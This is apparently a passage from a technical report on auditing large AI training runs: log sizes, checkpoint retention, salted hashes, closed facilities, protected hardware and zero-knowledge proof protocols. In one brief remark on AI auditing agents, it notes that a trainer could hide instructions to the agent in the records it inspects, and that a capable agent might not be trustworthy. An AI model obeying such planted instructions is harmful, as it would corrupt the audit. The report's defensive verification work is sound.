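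Published runs give a rough idea of how many other events to expect. Meta counted 466 interruptions in 54 days, including 47 planned ones for maintenance or for changes such as new settings or data. At that rate, a 75-day run would have about 650. If we assume 1,000 restarts and changes, each recorded with a full list of settings (100 kilobytes) and a list of all 16,384 chips (32 bytes each), plus 10,000 operator commands and approvals of 10 kilobytes each, the total is about 0.7 gigabytes. Ten times as many events would take about 7 gigabytes.

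| Record | Assumed size | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Step entries | 1 kilobyte per step | 1.2 GB |
| Data hashes | 32 bytes per sequence | 61 GB |
| Tensor hashes | 24 kilobytes per step | 29 GB |
| Settings, code versions, sessions, hardware | 11,000 events | 0.7 GB |
| Whole log | | 92 GB |

The file format also affects the size. In *Provenance Tracking in Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems*, Padovani, Anantharaj and Fiore (2025) found that the same provenance record took up 39.82 megabytes in JSON, a text format, and 2.74 megabytes when its measurements were stored in Zarr, a format for arrays of numbers. Compression reduced these sizes to 8.65 and 2.14 megabytes. Hashes offer much smaller savings because they look like random numbers and don't compress. Writing them as text would still double their size.

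A trainer that keeps its data could store only one Merkle root per step, which would take 38 megabytes instead of 61 gigabytes, and recompute the data hashes when needed. But an auditor could no longer check from the log alone that a sequence was absent, and the trainer could not delete the data without losing the hashes too.

### A certificate that can be checked as a stream

Training Witnesses, the system that Liu and Sharma built, would produce a much larger record. It stores a rolling hash for every sequence of L consecutive tokens, or almost one hash per token. Assuming 8 bytes per hash, the hashes for this run would take up 125 terabytes, twice as much as the tokens themselves at 4 bytes each.

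The system's signed record, called a certificate, grows in proportion to the number of steps. In Liu and Sharma's tests, it also grew roughly in proportion to the size of the model. Their largest model had 2 billion weights, so extrapolating to 405 billion would be unreliable.

The trainer doesn't have to store the certificate, because it can send each entry to the verifier as soon as the entry is ready. To check that an entry follows from the previous one, the verifier needs only the previous entry's hash, public key, and fingerprints of the weights and optimizer state. It can then discard the previous entry, so its memory use stays constant as the certificate grows. Sending 125 terabytes over 75 days requires about 19 megabytes per second, which a fast office internet connection can carry.

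A verifier who discards the entries can't search them for a passage later. Liu and Sharma's public website therefore puts the data hashes into a Bloom filter, a row of bits in which each hash switches on a few positions. If any of a passage's positions is off, the passage was not in the recorded data. If all are on, it probably was, though other passages may have switched them on by chance. By the standard formula, a filter with a 1 per cent rate of false matches needs 9.6 bits per hash, or 19 terabytes for this run. The filter doesn't record the step at which the model saw a passage.

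Logging rounding decisions, so that a different type of chip can reproduce the result, also takes a lot of space. Su and colleagues calculate that this would need 1,149 times as much storage as their own method, because the trainer has to record decisions throughout the model even when training only a small part of it.

### The files behind the hashes

One copy of the weights in a 16-bit format takes up 810 gigabytes, nearly nine times as much as the 92-gigabyte log. Saving the weights at 100 steps would take 81 terabytes, and saving them at every thousandth step would take about 1 petabyte (1,000 terabytes). Saving them at every step would take 972 petabytes, four times the 240 petabytes of storage that Meta had for Llama 3's pre-training.

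A replay also needs the optimizer state, which for Meta's optimizer, AdamW, means two averages per weight. If the trainer saves the weights and both averages as 32-bit numbers (an assumption), a checkpoint takes up

405 billion × 3 × 4 bytes = 4.86 terabytes

This is about 300 megabytes per chip, within the range of 1 megabyte to 4 gigabytes that Meta reports. The rest of the training state takes up almost no space.

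The intermediate results behind the tensor hashes are far larger. In 16-bit form they take up about 17 megabytes per token, or nearly 290 terabytes for one step with the largest batch, so the trainer can realistically only hash them and recompute them when a verifier asks.

The volume of system telemetry, such as temperature and power readings, depends on how often the trainer records it. If the trainer records 100 readings of 8 bytes from each chip every ten seconds, the total is 8.5 terabytes in 75 days, or 85 terabytes with readings every second. The log needs only a hash of each hour's file, or 1,800 hashes in all. Meta kept its record of communication between chips in a ring buffer, which overwrites its oldest entries, and saved trace data automatically when a job appeared to hang.

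Reinforcement learning adds text that the trainer may be unable to regenerate exactly. A run of 5,000 steps, with 1,024 prompts per step, 64 attempts per prompt and 10,000 tokens per attempt, would produce 328 million attempts that take up 13 terabytes. A 300-byte log entry for each attempt would add 98 gigabytes, doubling the size of the log.

Much of this text comes from attempts that the trainer may discard. In one part of Llama 3's post-training, Meta typically generated 10 to 30 answers to each prompt and selected the best. Saving only the selected answers would cut storage by a factor of about 10 to 30, but a verifier could no longer check how Meta had chosen them.

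| Content | Size |
|---|---|
| Weights, one 16-bit copy | 0.81 TB |
| Full training state, one copy | 4.9 TB |
| System telemetry (assumed) | 8.5 TB |
| Reinforcement-learning attempts (assumed) | 13 TB |
| Training tokens | 62 TB |
| Weights at every thousandth step | 972 TB |
| Full training state at every thousandth step | 5,800 TB |
| Weights at every step | 972,000 TB |
| Full training state at every step | 5,800,000 TB |

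### The time it takes to save

Meta's storage could sustain 2 terabytes per second, so saving the full state would take about 2.4 seconds, less than the 6 seconds that a training step took. In theory, Meta could have saved the state at every step, but its storage would have been full after three and a half days. Even the checkpoints Meta did save saturated the storage system for short periods.

When a run saves a checkpoint after every step, slower storage can make each save take longer than a step, which stalls training. *LayerCheck* (2026) compares ways of saving this often for three much smaller models. Its own method writes less of the state each time, but training still took 11.7 to 20 per cent longer than without checkpoints.

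*What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, describes network storage so slow that copying a 152-gigabyte model took about 50 minutes. At that speed, one full state of the 405-billion-weight model would take 27 hours to copy. The book recommends saving to a fast local disk first and copying to network storage in the background. It also suggests keeping at most two checkpoints, which is enough to recover from most crashes but deletes the history a verifier would need.

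The book also warns that a file can seem to save correctly but end up in a container's temporary storage and vanish. The log would then contain the hash of a checkpoint that no longer exists. To prevent this, the trainer should read the file back from its final location and hash that copy.

### What each retention policy gives up

To save space, a trainer can keep checkpoints only at intervals. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) explains how a verifier can still test a step in between, by starting from the nearest earlier checkpoint and recomputing the steps that follow. For the 405-billion-weight model, testing one randomly chosen step would take this long on average:

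| Full state saved every | Storage | Steps to replay | Time on 16,384 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 58 PB | 50 | 5 minutes |
| 1,000 steps | 5.8 PB | 500 | 52 minutes |
| 10,000 steps | 0.58 PB | 5,000 | 8.6 hours |

A verifier with only 128 chips of the same speed would need 4.6 days instead of 52 minutes.

Saving checkpoints more often can increase the compute an audit takes. Su and colleagues estimate that training plus a 5 per cent replay takes 16.5 times as much compute as training alone if the provider saves a checkpoint at every step, and 1.14 times as much if it saves one every 2,000 steps. The verifiers replay about the same number of steps in both cases, but they must load and authenticate many more checkpoints when the intervals are short.

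Measurements in the log can help a verifier choose which steps to replay. The loss and the size of the weight update at every step take up only 19 megabytes for the whole run. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), a method for auditing outsourced training, ranked the steps of a short run by how unusual these two numbers were and drew most of its sample from the top 15 per cent. When five of the 100 steps had used four times the proper learning rate, it needed 12 samples for a 90 per cent chance of picking at least one of them, while random sampling needed 37, and the audit took 49 per cent less time.

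The ranking didn't help when the trainer had skipped five updates, because none of those steps was in the top group. The audit then needed 46 samples and took 38 per cent longer than when steps were chosen at random. Xia and colleagues also knew which steps were false when they set the sample sizes, but a real auditor wouldn't.

The main retention policies compare as follows:

| Policy | What the trainer keeps | Storage | Checks it gives up |
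|---|---|---|---|
| Keep for good | Full state every 1,000 steps | 5.8 PB | None because of later deletion |
| Keep until audited | The same, then only the log and final weights | 5.8 PB, then 0.9 TB | Replays to answer later accusations or to repeat the audit |
| Keep only sampled segments | 1% of segments of 100 steps | 0.78 PB | Direct replay of the other 99% |
| Recompute from sparse checkpoints | Full state every 10,000 steps | 0.58 PB | Quick tests, and most tests if replay isn't exact |

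At an assumed price of 10 dollars per terabyte per month, storing 5.8 petabytes of checkpoints permanently would cost about 700,000 dollars a year. That is less than 1 percent of the 100 million dollars that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume as the budget for a run of this size. At the same price, the log would cost about one dollar a month, so the trainer has no financial reason to delete it.

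If the trainer keeps files for an audit only temporarily, the verifier has to act before the trainer deletes them. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a rolling window of the weights from the last 100 steps, which would take up 81 terabytes and cover only about ten minutes of training. To test an older step, the verifier would need a replay from a permanent checkpoint. The window also leaves out the optimizer state, so the verifier could use the saved weights to check how the model processed a batch, but not to check the full weight update.

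Nguyen and colleagues cut checkpoint storage by a factor of 5 to 17 by keeping only randomly drawn segments after each pass through the data. A large language model may go through most of its data only once, so its trainer would have to draw segments more often to save space. In Nguyen and colleagues' small experiments, a single false segment had a 1.5 to 12 per cent chance of being drawn, compared with 1 per cent in the example above. The trainer also deletes most of the weights that a verifier would need to look for unusually large changes. The trainer could log the size of every change first, but the verifier could directly confirm those sizes only for the segments that remain.

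A verifier can test any step from sparse checkpoints, but only if the replay is exact or nearly exact. Xia and colleagues repeated 2,100 steps of fine-tuning bit for bit, on models with 7 to 14 billion weights and with matching hardware and software. They restarted from a checkpoint every few steps, so the result doesn't show that a replay of 10,000 steps on thousands of chips would also match. Each checkpoint also matters more when there are few of them. If one is damaged, the verifier has to start 10,000 steps earlier, which adds about 17 hours on the full cluster.

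## How can sensitive records be checked without being handed over?

The whole log of a very large run would fit on a laptop, and someone who copied it could learn for nothing what the trainer spent millions finding out. Each kind of record is sensitive for a different reason:

| Record | What it would reveal | Who it matters to |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration diffs and data mix | Settings and proportions that worked, and those the trainer abandoned | Competitors |
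| Data manifest | Websites, books and datasets the trainer used | Copyright owners considering a lawsuit |
| Operator sessions | Who worked when, what they typed, what they got wrong | Staff |
| Code versions and hardware | Network layout, software with known faults, accounts with write access | Attackers |
| Checkpoints | The model itself | Thieves |

Records of failures can be as valuable to a competitor as records of successes. Marin's account of its failed repairs, for example, could save another team from paying for the same experiments.

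In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider a list of a company's data centres much less sensitive than an account of what the company does in them, which would include its weights and algorithms. They point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

Some of these interests deserve more protection than others. An engineer's private messages have little to do with most provenance claims. A copyright owner who wants to see the source list may have a legitimate claim against the trainer, and a court can order the trainer to disclose the list.

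### Why a hash can give the content away

A hash hides a file only if nobody can guess what the file contains. If a trainer publishes a hash of every training document, a newspaper can hash its own articles and look for matches in the list. The trainer may have wanted only to show that its records hadn't changed since a certain date, without revealing what was in them, but anyone can now search the list for a document they already have.

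Settings are even easier to guess. Suppose a run has ten settings and an outsider can think of 20 plausible values for each. If the trainer hashes every setting separately, the outsider needs at most 200 guesses. Hashing all ten together raises the maximum to 20^10, or about 10 trillion, but a graphics processor that computes 10 billion hashes per second could try them all in 17 minutes.

A Merkle root over a long list is much safer, because the outsider would have to guess every item to recompute it. But an inclusion proof exposes some of the hashes below the root. In the earlier four-item example, the verifier who asked for C also received d, the hash of item D. If D had been a short settings file, the verifier could have worked out its contents without asking for it.

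To prevent such guessing, the trainer adds a long random string, called a salt, to each item before hashing it. Suppose, as a toy example, that the hash is the last two digits of 3 × salt + 7 × item, the item is a learning rate of 1, 2 or 3 ten-thousandths, and the published hash is 56. The item could be 1 with a salt of 83, 2 with a salt of 14, or 3 with a salt of 45, so an outsider who doesn't know the salt can't tell which it is. With this toy rule, the trainer could also lie later about which item it had committed to, but SHA-256 prevents that.

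Each leaf needs its own salt. If all the leaves shared one salt, the trainer would reveal it when opening the first entry, and the verifier could then guess the other entries.

Salts also stop honest verifiers from searching the log. The newspaper can no longer test an article by itself and has to ask the trainer, who has a reason to refuse. It also can't use a sparse Merkle tree to confirm that an article is absent, because it can't work out where in the tree the article would be. Liu and Sharma instead chose to let anyone search their system's data hashes for a passage on a public website.

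A trainer can let an auditor search without letting everyone do so by hashing each document twice:

leaf = H( salt ‖ H(document) )

The public sees only the root. The auditor receives the inner hashes and the salts, which take up about 1 terabyte for 15.6 billion documents, and checks that they produce the published root. The auditor can then sort the inner hashes and look up any document the newspaper submits. If the article is there, the auditor can prove it to the newspaper with the salt and an inclusion proof, but the newspaper has to trust the auditor if the answer is that the article isn't there.

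### Deleting personal data from an append-only log

European data-protection law gives people a right to have their personal data erased in certain circumstances, and text from the web is full of names, addresses and private details.

The trainer should keep this data outside the append-only log and enter only hashes, as with session recordings that may contain passwords. Here, the hashes also need salts. When the trainer has to delete a document, it destroys the text, the inner hash and the salt. The leaf stays in place and the root still matches, but nobody can link the leaf to the document, even with a copy of it. If the hash were unsalted, someone with a copy could still confirm that the trainer had used the document, so a regulator might well treat the hash as personal data too.

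The trainer should therefore generate each salt independently. Computing them all from one secret key would save space, but as long as the trainer kept the key, it could recompute any salt it claimed to have destroyed. Independent salts for 15.6 billion documents take up 499 gigabytes, which is very little compared with the petabytes of checkpoints.

The same approach works for staff. The log can record "operator 31", while a separate file links the number to a person. The trainer can later remove the name from that file without changing the log.

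A deletion needs an entry of its own:

```
entry            5120
type             deletion
item             document 8,114,203,377
reason           erasure request 771
used at          step 402,118
destroyed        text, inner hash, salt, backups
```

Once the trainer destroys the document, a verifier can no longer replay step 402,118 exactly, and a replay that starts earlier will differ from the original run from that step on. If there is time, the trainer can have an auditor replay that part of the run first.

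A dishonest company that had trained on benchmark questions could also delete the file and claim that privacy required it. The log would at least show how many documents the company had deleted and when, and a verifier could ask for evidence that the deletion requests came from outside the company. A lawsuit may require the trainer to preserve the same records, and a court may then need to decide which duty comes first. Deleting a document from the records doesn't change a model already trained on it.

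### Opening single entries

Checking a private log takes the fewest resources with selective disclosure, in which the trainer opens a few entries and keeps the rest closed. If the trainer builds a small Merkle tree over the settings in each configuration entry, it can reveal one setting without the others. To support a claim that a model was trained from scratch, it could show that the starting checkpoint setting was empty at step 0 while keeping the learning rate secret. The proof is about a kilobyte.

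The verifier should decide which entries to open, since the trainer would choose the flattering ones. A good request covers the same item throughout the run, such as the starting-checkpoint setting in every configuration entry. But if ten verifiers each ask for a different tenth of the settings, they can pool the answers and obtain all of them.

Selective disclosure also can't replace a replay, because a verifier needs all the inputs of a training step to repeat it. If the trainer won't hand these over, the verifier has to run the replay where the trainer can control what data leaves, or accept a proof that the replay succeeded.

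### A closed facility

Baker and colleagues describe a small computing cluster that the trainer and the verifier secure together. The verifier supplies and operates the machines, so it can trust the results. The trainer controls the room around them, and its guards supervise the operators, search them for storage devices when they leave, and limit how much data goes out. The room may need a metal enclosure to block radio signals. The trainer can then bring in its weights, data and code, and the verifier takes away little more than a pass or fail result.

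Limiting the output protects large secrets far better than small ones. One thousand yes-or-no answers carry at most 1,000 bits, while a model with 405 billion 16-bit weights contains 6.5 trillion bits. But four answers are enough to identify a learning rate among 16 possible values. The trainer therefore also needs to see the questions in advance, or at least agree on the topics they may cover.

A fixed program, a human auditor or an AI agent can run the test. A fixed program is the easiest to vet, but its designers have to foresee every way a trainer might cheat. A human auditor can investigate a suspicious result but will remember the records. An AI agent could also investigate, and the two sides could erase its memory afterwards. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that AI systems could do much of this work within one to four years, but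 warned that a model capable enough for the task might not be trustworthy. The agent would also have to resist manipulation, since a trainer could hide instructions to it in the records being inspected.

### Protected hardware

Confidential Computing, a feature of some recent chips, aims to provide an isolated area inside the processor. The trainer and the verifier encrypt their data so that only a program both have inspected, running on a particular chip, can read it. The chip runs the program and signs the result. According to Baker and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute has used such chips to run confidential safety evaluations in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

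Sensitive records can be checked quickly without being handed over. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) cites systems that took 1.05 to 2.13 times as long as an ordinary run, although these figures come from two old and fairly small image models.

The weakness of protected hardware is the chip's security. Baker and colleagues report that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's versions of this technology and related security features in 2024. A flaw in the hardware usually can't be repaired after manufacture, and replacing 4 million Nvidia H100 processors would cost about $120 billion. Protected hardware may be good enough for a customer checking a supplier, but it is a poor basis for an agreement between rival states, one of which may control the chip's manufacturer.

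### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. The trainer first writes the calculation as equations. If a tiny model has weights 4 and 5 and receives inputs 2 and 3, its output is 2 × 4 + 3 × 5 = 23. The trainer commits to all five numbers and proves that they satisfy the equation, without revealing any of them. The verifier's random challenges make a false proof extremely unlikely to pass.

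A language model needs trillions of such equations. According to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), general proof systems take at least 1,000 times as much computation as the original calculation, because they add computationally intensive cryptography to every elementary step.

Proof times have fallen fastest for inference, the use of a finished model. In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) list an older system that takes almost 15 minutes to prove that a model with 13 billion weights processed 2,048 tokens correctly, or about 0.4 seconds per token. They also list a newer system, from the company Attestable, that handles 53 tokens per second with a 31-billion-weight model on a single H100. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) applied such proofs to DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights,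 though its programs ran slowly on ordinary processors.

Training is harder to prove, because the proof must also cover the updates to the weights. For models with 3 to 13 billion weights, Xia and colleagues report that proving one step of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself, even though their fine-tuning changes only a small set of added weights.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by proving something about the finished model instead. The trainer commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses some test texts, and the trainer proves what score the model gets on them. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving the main operations takes 131 seconds, regardless of how long the model trained. A copyright owner could use this to find out whether a model predicts a particular book suspiciously well, without seeing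 the weights. But the proof doesn't show how the trainer made the model, so it can't support a claim that the model was trained from scratch. The model's architecture also has to be public.

The four ways of checking compare as follows:

| Method | What the verifier learns | What the verifier must trust | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective disclosure | The opened entries | Hashes | About a kilobyte per entry |
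| Closed facility | A short result | Its own machines and operators | A separate cluster, with guards |
| Protected hardware | A signed result | The chip and its manufacturer | 1.05–2.13 times the running time, on small models |
| Zero-knowledge proof | That the statement is true | Cryptography and the checking program | About 1,000 times the running time, for light fine-tuning |

### A protocol for a whole training run

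Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues published the most detailed plan for using zero-knowledge proofs on a very large run in June 2026. It covers the pre-training of dense models.

The trainer begins by writing a private specification of one complete training step. This describes the model's layers, the optimizer, the number format, the order of additions, and how the program chooses each batch. Before training, the trainer publishes a single hash:

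commitment = H( H(specification) ‖ root of dataset ‖ root of initial weights )

During the run, the developer publishes Merkle roots of intermediate results at every step, while network taps hash the traffic between servers. In the formal version of the protocol, the taps mix a secret key into their hashes. Otherwise, an auditor could confirm a guess about the traffic by hashing it and comparing the results.

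The auditor commits to a random number before training but reveals it only after the trainer's records are final and the auditor has signed them. The number determines which steps, layers and individual values the auditor will check. The trainer therefore can't know in advance which ones will be checked, and the auditor can't change the selection afterwards.

To answer a challenge, the trainer repeats the chosen step on its own chips and feeds the results into a public checking program as hidden inputs. The program confirms that these inputs match the published roots, then recalculates a sample of the values using the chips' rounding rules. Earlier proof systems instead convert the model to whole-number arithmetic, so they prove a slightly different calculation from the one the chips performed. If an error affects 1 per cent of the values in a matrix, the chance of missing it with a sample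 of 4,605 values is about 1 in 10^20.

The protocol produces three types of proof:

1. The genesis proof ties the commitment to real work. The auditor picks random items from the committed dataset, and the trainer proves that it ran one full training step on them, starting from the committed weights.
2. Step proofs show that sampled steps later in the run followed the specification and agree with the published roots and the recorded traffic.
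3. Ex-ante attestations, which the trainer makes before the run, set limits that every later proof must respect. The trainer might promise to stay below a certain amount of compute, to use no reinforcement learning, or to keep the share of documents that a public filter flags below some level.

For a limit on compute, each proof carries a running total:

F(t) = F(t − 1) + operations in step t, where F(t) ≤ limit

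A model with 405 billion weights and batches of 16 million tokens needs about 3.9 × 10¹⁹ operations per step. If the limit is 4 × 10²⁵ operations, the trainer could produce valid proofs for about the first 1.03 million steps, but not for any step after that.

If a trainer secretly used a larger model to get around the limit, the shape of its committed weights would not match the specification. If it trained on twice as much data as it declared, about half of its steps would contain undeclared data, and seven random checks would have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one of those steps. Any extra steps would also show up in the traffic.

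The auditor never sees the weights, data or specification. The public records do reveal the number of layers, the length of the run and the model's approximate size, which regulators may require the trainer to disclose anyway.

### What the protocol would cost

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect the trainer's own costs to rise by about 2 to 10 per cent, mostly because the calculations must repeat exactly. The proofs come on top of that. For a run with a budget of 100 million dollars, they suggest this mix:

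| Check | Number | Dollars each | Total in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| One calculation | 10,000 | 12 | 120,000 |
| One layer, forwards or backwards | 500 | 60 | 30,000 |
| Six consecutive layers | 100 | 360 | 36,000 |
| One whole step | 10 | 14,000 | 140,000 |
| All checks | | | 326,000 |

An auditor checking only a compute limit might spend 15,000 to 25,000 dollars. Guarding against any kind of cheating could take 500 to 1,000 whole-step proofs, costing 7 to 14 million dollars in total. These figures assume a proving speed that nobody has yet measured for this system.

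An earlier estimate was far higher. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite Baker and colleagues as estimating that a zero-knowledge proof would multiply the computation needed for training by about 500,000 and would reveal the model's architecture. At that rate, the chips that could train Llama 3's largest model in 67 days would need about 92,000 years to produce the proof.

The two estimates are for different guarantees. The high one assumes that the trainer proves the entire calculation, while the low one assumes the new protocol, which samples both the steps and the values within each step. Sampling values makes proving a whole step roughly 100,000 times cheaper, at 14,000 dollars. Proving all 1.2 million steps would still cost 17 billion dollars, or about 170 times the training budget, so the low estimate depends on leaving nearly all steps unproved.

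Random checks can easily miss evidence against a claim like "from scratch". If the trainer swapped in another model's weights at one of 1.2 million steps, an auditor who checks 1,000 steps at random has less than a 0.1 per cent chance of picking that step. To look for the largest change instead, as Jia and colleagues did, the auditor would need the trainer to prove how much the hidden weights changed at every step, and the published cost estimates don't include those proofs.

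The protocol doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models. To cover them, the trainer would have to commit to the choice of sub-networks for each token at every step and prove that these choices were correct. This is a serious gap, since many recent large models, including Trinity Large, are of this type. The protocol also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because a proof would have to include the reward and the model's generation of its training text. It doesn't cover runs spread over several data centres or traffic inside a server either.

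The biggest technical risk is that nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, which calculates the corrections to the weights, for a complete language model in the arithmetic that chips normally use. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a working demonstration is possible within about 36 months, but they acknowledge that a fundamental obstacle would force them to redesign the protocol.

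### Publishing almost everything

A trainer that publishes its data and settings no longer needs to hide them from verifiers. Marin publishes both, as does the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi. On 3 September 2026 MBZUAI (2026) announced K2 Horizon, a group of six models with 0.9 billion to 375 billion weights, and described them all as fully open, including their weights, code, training data and methodology. Hector Liu, who directs one of the institute's laboratories, said developers could "verify every claim we make along the way".

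That was premature for the largest model. According to its model card, IFM's *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8*, the institute had released only the final checkpoint, and the intermediate checkpoints, data and training code were still to come. Someone with only the card and the weights could test how well the model performed but not check where it came from.

A log is still useful when the trainer releases everything, because outsiders can't tell from a published dataset whether it is the one the trainer used, or all of it. If the trainer committed to the Merkle roots of its data before training, anyone could at least confirm that the released files were the declared ones, and anyone with enough chips could replay part of the run.

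A company can choose to publish its learning rate, but it may not have the right to publish its staff's messages or other people's copyrighted books. Personal data is the hardest case, because once thousands of people have downloaded a dataset, the company can no longer delete a document from every copy when the person it describes asks.

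## Which records do existing schemes ask for, and what do they miss?

This section compares five published formats for recording how a program or model was produced. None covers every record described so far, partly because their designers had different checks in mind.

The oldest scheme, SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), is an industry specification for ordinary software. The current version, 1.2, added rules for source code (SLSA, 2025). Its build format has three levels. At Level 1, a description of the build only has to exist. At Level 2, the build platform (the service that carries out the build) must generate and sign that description. At Level 3, the platform must also isolate each build and keep the signing key away from the code it is building.

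The others are specific to machine learning. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes six claims that a trainer should sign. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a system that records each operation in a training pipeline. Ojewale and colleagues log technical events alongside decisions. The last column is a per-step transcript, represented by Liu and Sharma's system, Training Witnesses.

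| Record | SLSA | Tan and colleagues | Spoczynski and colleagues | Ojewale and colleagues | Liu and Sharma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished model | Hash | Hash | Signed hash | Identifier, checksum | Hash of each released checkpoint |
| Starting weights | Dependency, best effort | No separate field | Hash, link to earlier record | Name, version, source | Full starting state, given to the verifier |
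| Data | Dependency, best effort | Versions or hashes, sampling policy | Hashes, preprocessing | Version, origin, optional hash | Hashes of every batch |
| Code | Dependency, best effort | Commits, packages, container hash | Measured software environment | Commit | Hash of the update program |
| Settings | Complete at Level 3 | Hash only | Values and changes | Values, such as learning rate and seed | Only as part of the program or state |
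| Optimizer state | No field | No field | No field | No field | Hash before and after each step |
| States during the run | Optional by-products | Checksum of the training log | Checkpoints | Saved checkpoints | Fingerprint at every step |
| Hardware | Platform identifier | Chip type and drivers, hash only | Signed measurement of the host processor | No field | No field in the step entries |
| People | Signer | Signer | Signer | Actor, approvals, reasons | No field |

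Only the transcript has a field for the optimizer state, which a verifier needs to replay any step. Tan and colleagues' six claims also have no separate field for the starting weights. A company that had fine-tuned a competitor's model could fill in all six truthfully, and a reader would learn of the competitor's model only if the configuration named it.

### Attesting inputs and outputs

Google (2023) argued on its security blog that training is a kind of build, so trainers can use SLSA without special extensions. In SLSA's fields, one stretch of an invented run might look like this:

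```
subject               state after step 90,000, hash d27e...
buildType             one stretch of training
externalParameters    start from: /checkpoints/80000
                      learning rate: 0.0002
resolvedDependencies  /checkpoints/80000, hash 61fb...
                      training code, commit 7a04...
                      dataset, root 33b6...
builder.id            the trainer's cluster
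byproducts            complete settings, hash 0c9d...
```

The external parameters are the choices of whoever ordered the build, and the resolved dependencies are the files it used. The format also has optional fields for start and finish times.

The best argument for this approach is that it needs almost no storage or computing power. Even if the trainer listed 15,600 data files separately, at 200 bytes each, the statement would be about 3 megabytes. A customer can check the signature and the model's hash without AI chips, using tools that software companies already have. Google notes that if someone finds a flaw in a training library, the library's users can quickly identify the models they need to retrain.

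A signature also makes someone answerable for the statement. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry coalition on AI security, recommends that producers sign three kinds of claims: that a model has a certain hash, that a certain process produced it from certain inputs, or that it has some property, such as a test score. Customers decide whose claims to accept, and can stop trusting a signer who turns out to have lied. The paper advises signing as early as possible, because an insider could alter the model between training and publication.

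At Level 3, SLSA requires a complete list of external parameters but only a best-effort list of dependencies. In the example, the trainer must therefore disclose the path /checkpoints/80000 but may omit the hash that identifies which file was there. The list of datasets may also be incomplete, so the absence of dataset X is weak evidence that the model did not train on it.

The approach also depends on trusting the platform. This is reasonable when one company runs the platform and another uses it, but a trainer that runs its own cluster would be vouching for itself. For closed-source software, SLSA offers no solution to a malicious producer.

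Comparing training to a build also has a weakness. Developers can in principle regenerate a lost build log by repeating the build, as Cesarano and Monperrus point out, but not a lost training record. SLSA recommends leaving out most intermediate files, except those likely to be useful later and hard to reproduce. Checkpoints often meet both conditions, but SLSA's field for them is optional.

Tan and colleagues propose enforcing the claims with an automatic gate. Before a model, dataset or software package enters a company's training or production systems, the gate checks its signed claims, scans its files, and allows, quarantines or blocks it. In their example, the gate quarantines a checkpoint that a team downloaded because it is unsigned and its format can run hidden code.

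The claims include the settings and the chip type only as hashes, which protects trade secrets but leaves readers without the values until the trainer reveals them. Tan and colleagues don't mention adding a salt, and without one an outsider could probably guess a chip and driver version. Their four-page paper is only a proposal, which describes how they would measure the gate's coverage, delays and false alarms but contains no results.

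Atlas produces a signed record for each operation and links these records into a chain. Each record contains the hashes of the operation's inputs and outputs, and the hash of the record for each input. A verifier can follow these links from a deployed model back to the original data. The training code runs in a protected area of the processor, whose key signs the record, so Atlas depends less on trusting whoever operates the machines.

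Spoczynski and colleagues built a prototype for Kubeflow, a system that runs machine-learning pipelines. A program running alongside the pipeline collects the records and sends them to a modified version of Rekor, an existing tamper-evident log. They tested it by fine-tuning BERT, which is a small language model, and versions of a search-ranking model based on two models with about 2 billion weights each. Logging added less than 8 per cent to training time, mostly from creating the records. Caching and parallel checks cut verification time by up to half.

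The tests were preliminary, and Spoczynski and colleagues don't give figures for individual runs. The prototype protects the host processor, but it can't yet attest what happens inside graphics processors and other accelerators. Coordinating protected areas across several machines is also future work. Large models train on thousands of accelerators, so it is hard to predict Atlas's overhead at that scale from the 8 per cent figure.

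### Recording every change of state

A statement of a training run's inputs and outputs is hard to check because hardly anyone can afford to repeat the run. If the trainer swapped in other weights halfway through, every listed file could still be genuine. A transcript divides the run into steps that a verifier can test separately. Each step must begin with the state in which the previous one ended, so the trainer cannot hide a change between steps. A verifier who checks steps at random can still miss a false one.

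Transcripts differ in what they record. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), a scheme for pricing training data, uses a light one. After each step or at chosen checkpoints, the trainer logs the step number, the documents in the batch, the model's scores on validation data, and a commitment to the new weights. An auditor then checks the dataset's hash, the chain of entries, the first and last weights, and the consistency of the reported scores. None of these checks recomputes an update, so a trainer could list legitimate batches beside weights that did not come from training on them and still pass the audit.

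Akgül and colleagues include more in each link of their chain:

h(t+1) = H( h(t) ‖ H(Δ(t)) ‖ η(t) ‖ m(t) )

Here Δ(t) is the change to the weights, η(t) is the learning rate, and m(t) contains a commitment to the batch, the step number and the schedule. The scheme commits to the optimizer state separately. A zero-knowledge proof shows that each update followed the rules, but it assumes fixed settings.

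Su and colleagues make a similar assumption, since their scheme fixes the whole plan before training starts. This makes replay simple, because any departure from the plan counts as an error. Nguyen and colleagues object that a provenance system can't demand a fixed procedure, since researchers often search for the right model design and training method as they go. The Marin 32B run supports their objection, because most of its important changes were responses to problems nobody had planned for.

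### Recording decisions and approvals

A perfect transcript could prove that a model trained on a certain book, but it would not show who judged the book's licence acceptable. Ojewale and colleagues argue that accountability requires people who can be questioned and may face consequences, so their log covers decisions as well as technical events. For pre-training, it would record who authorised the run, any exceptions for particular data sources, and who decided which version to release.

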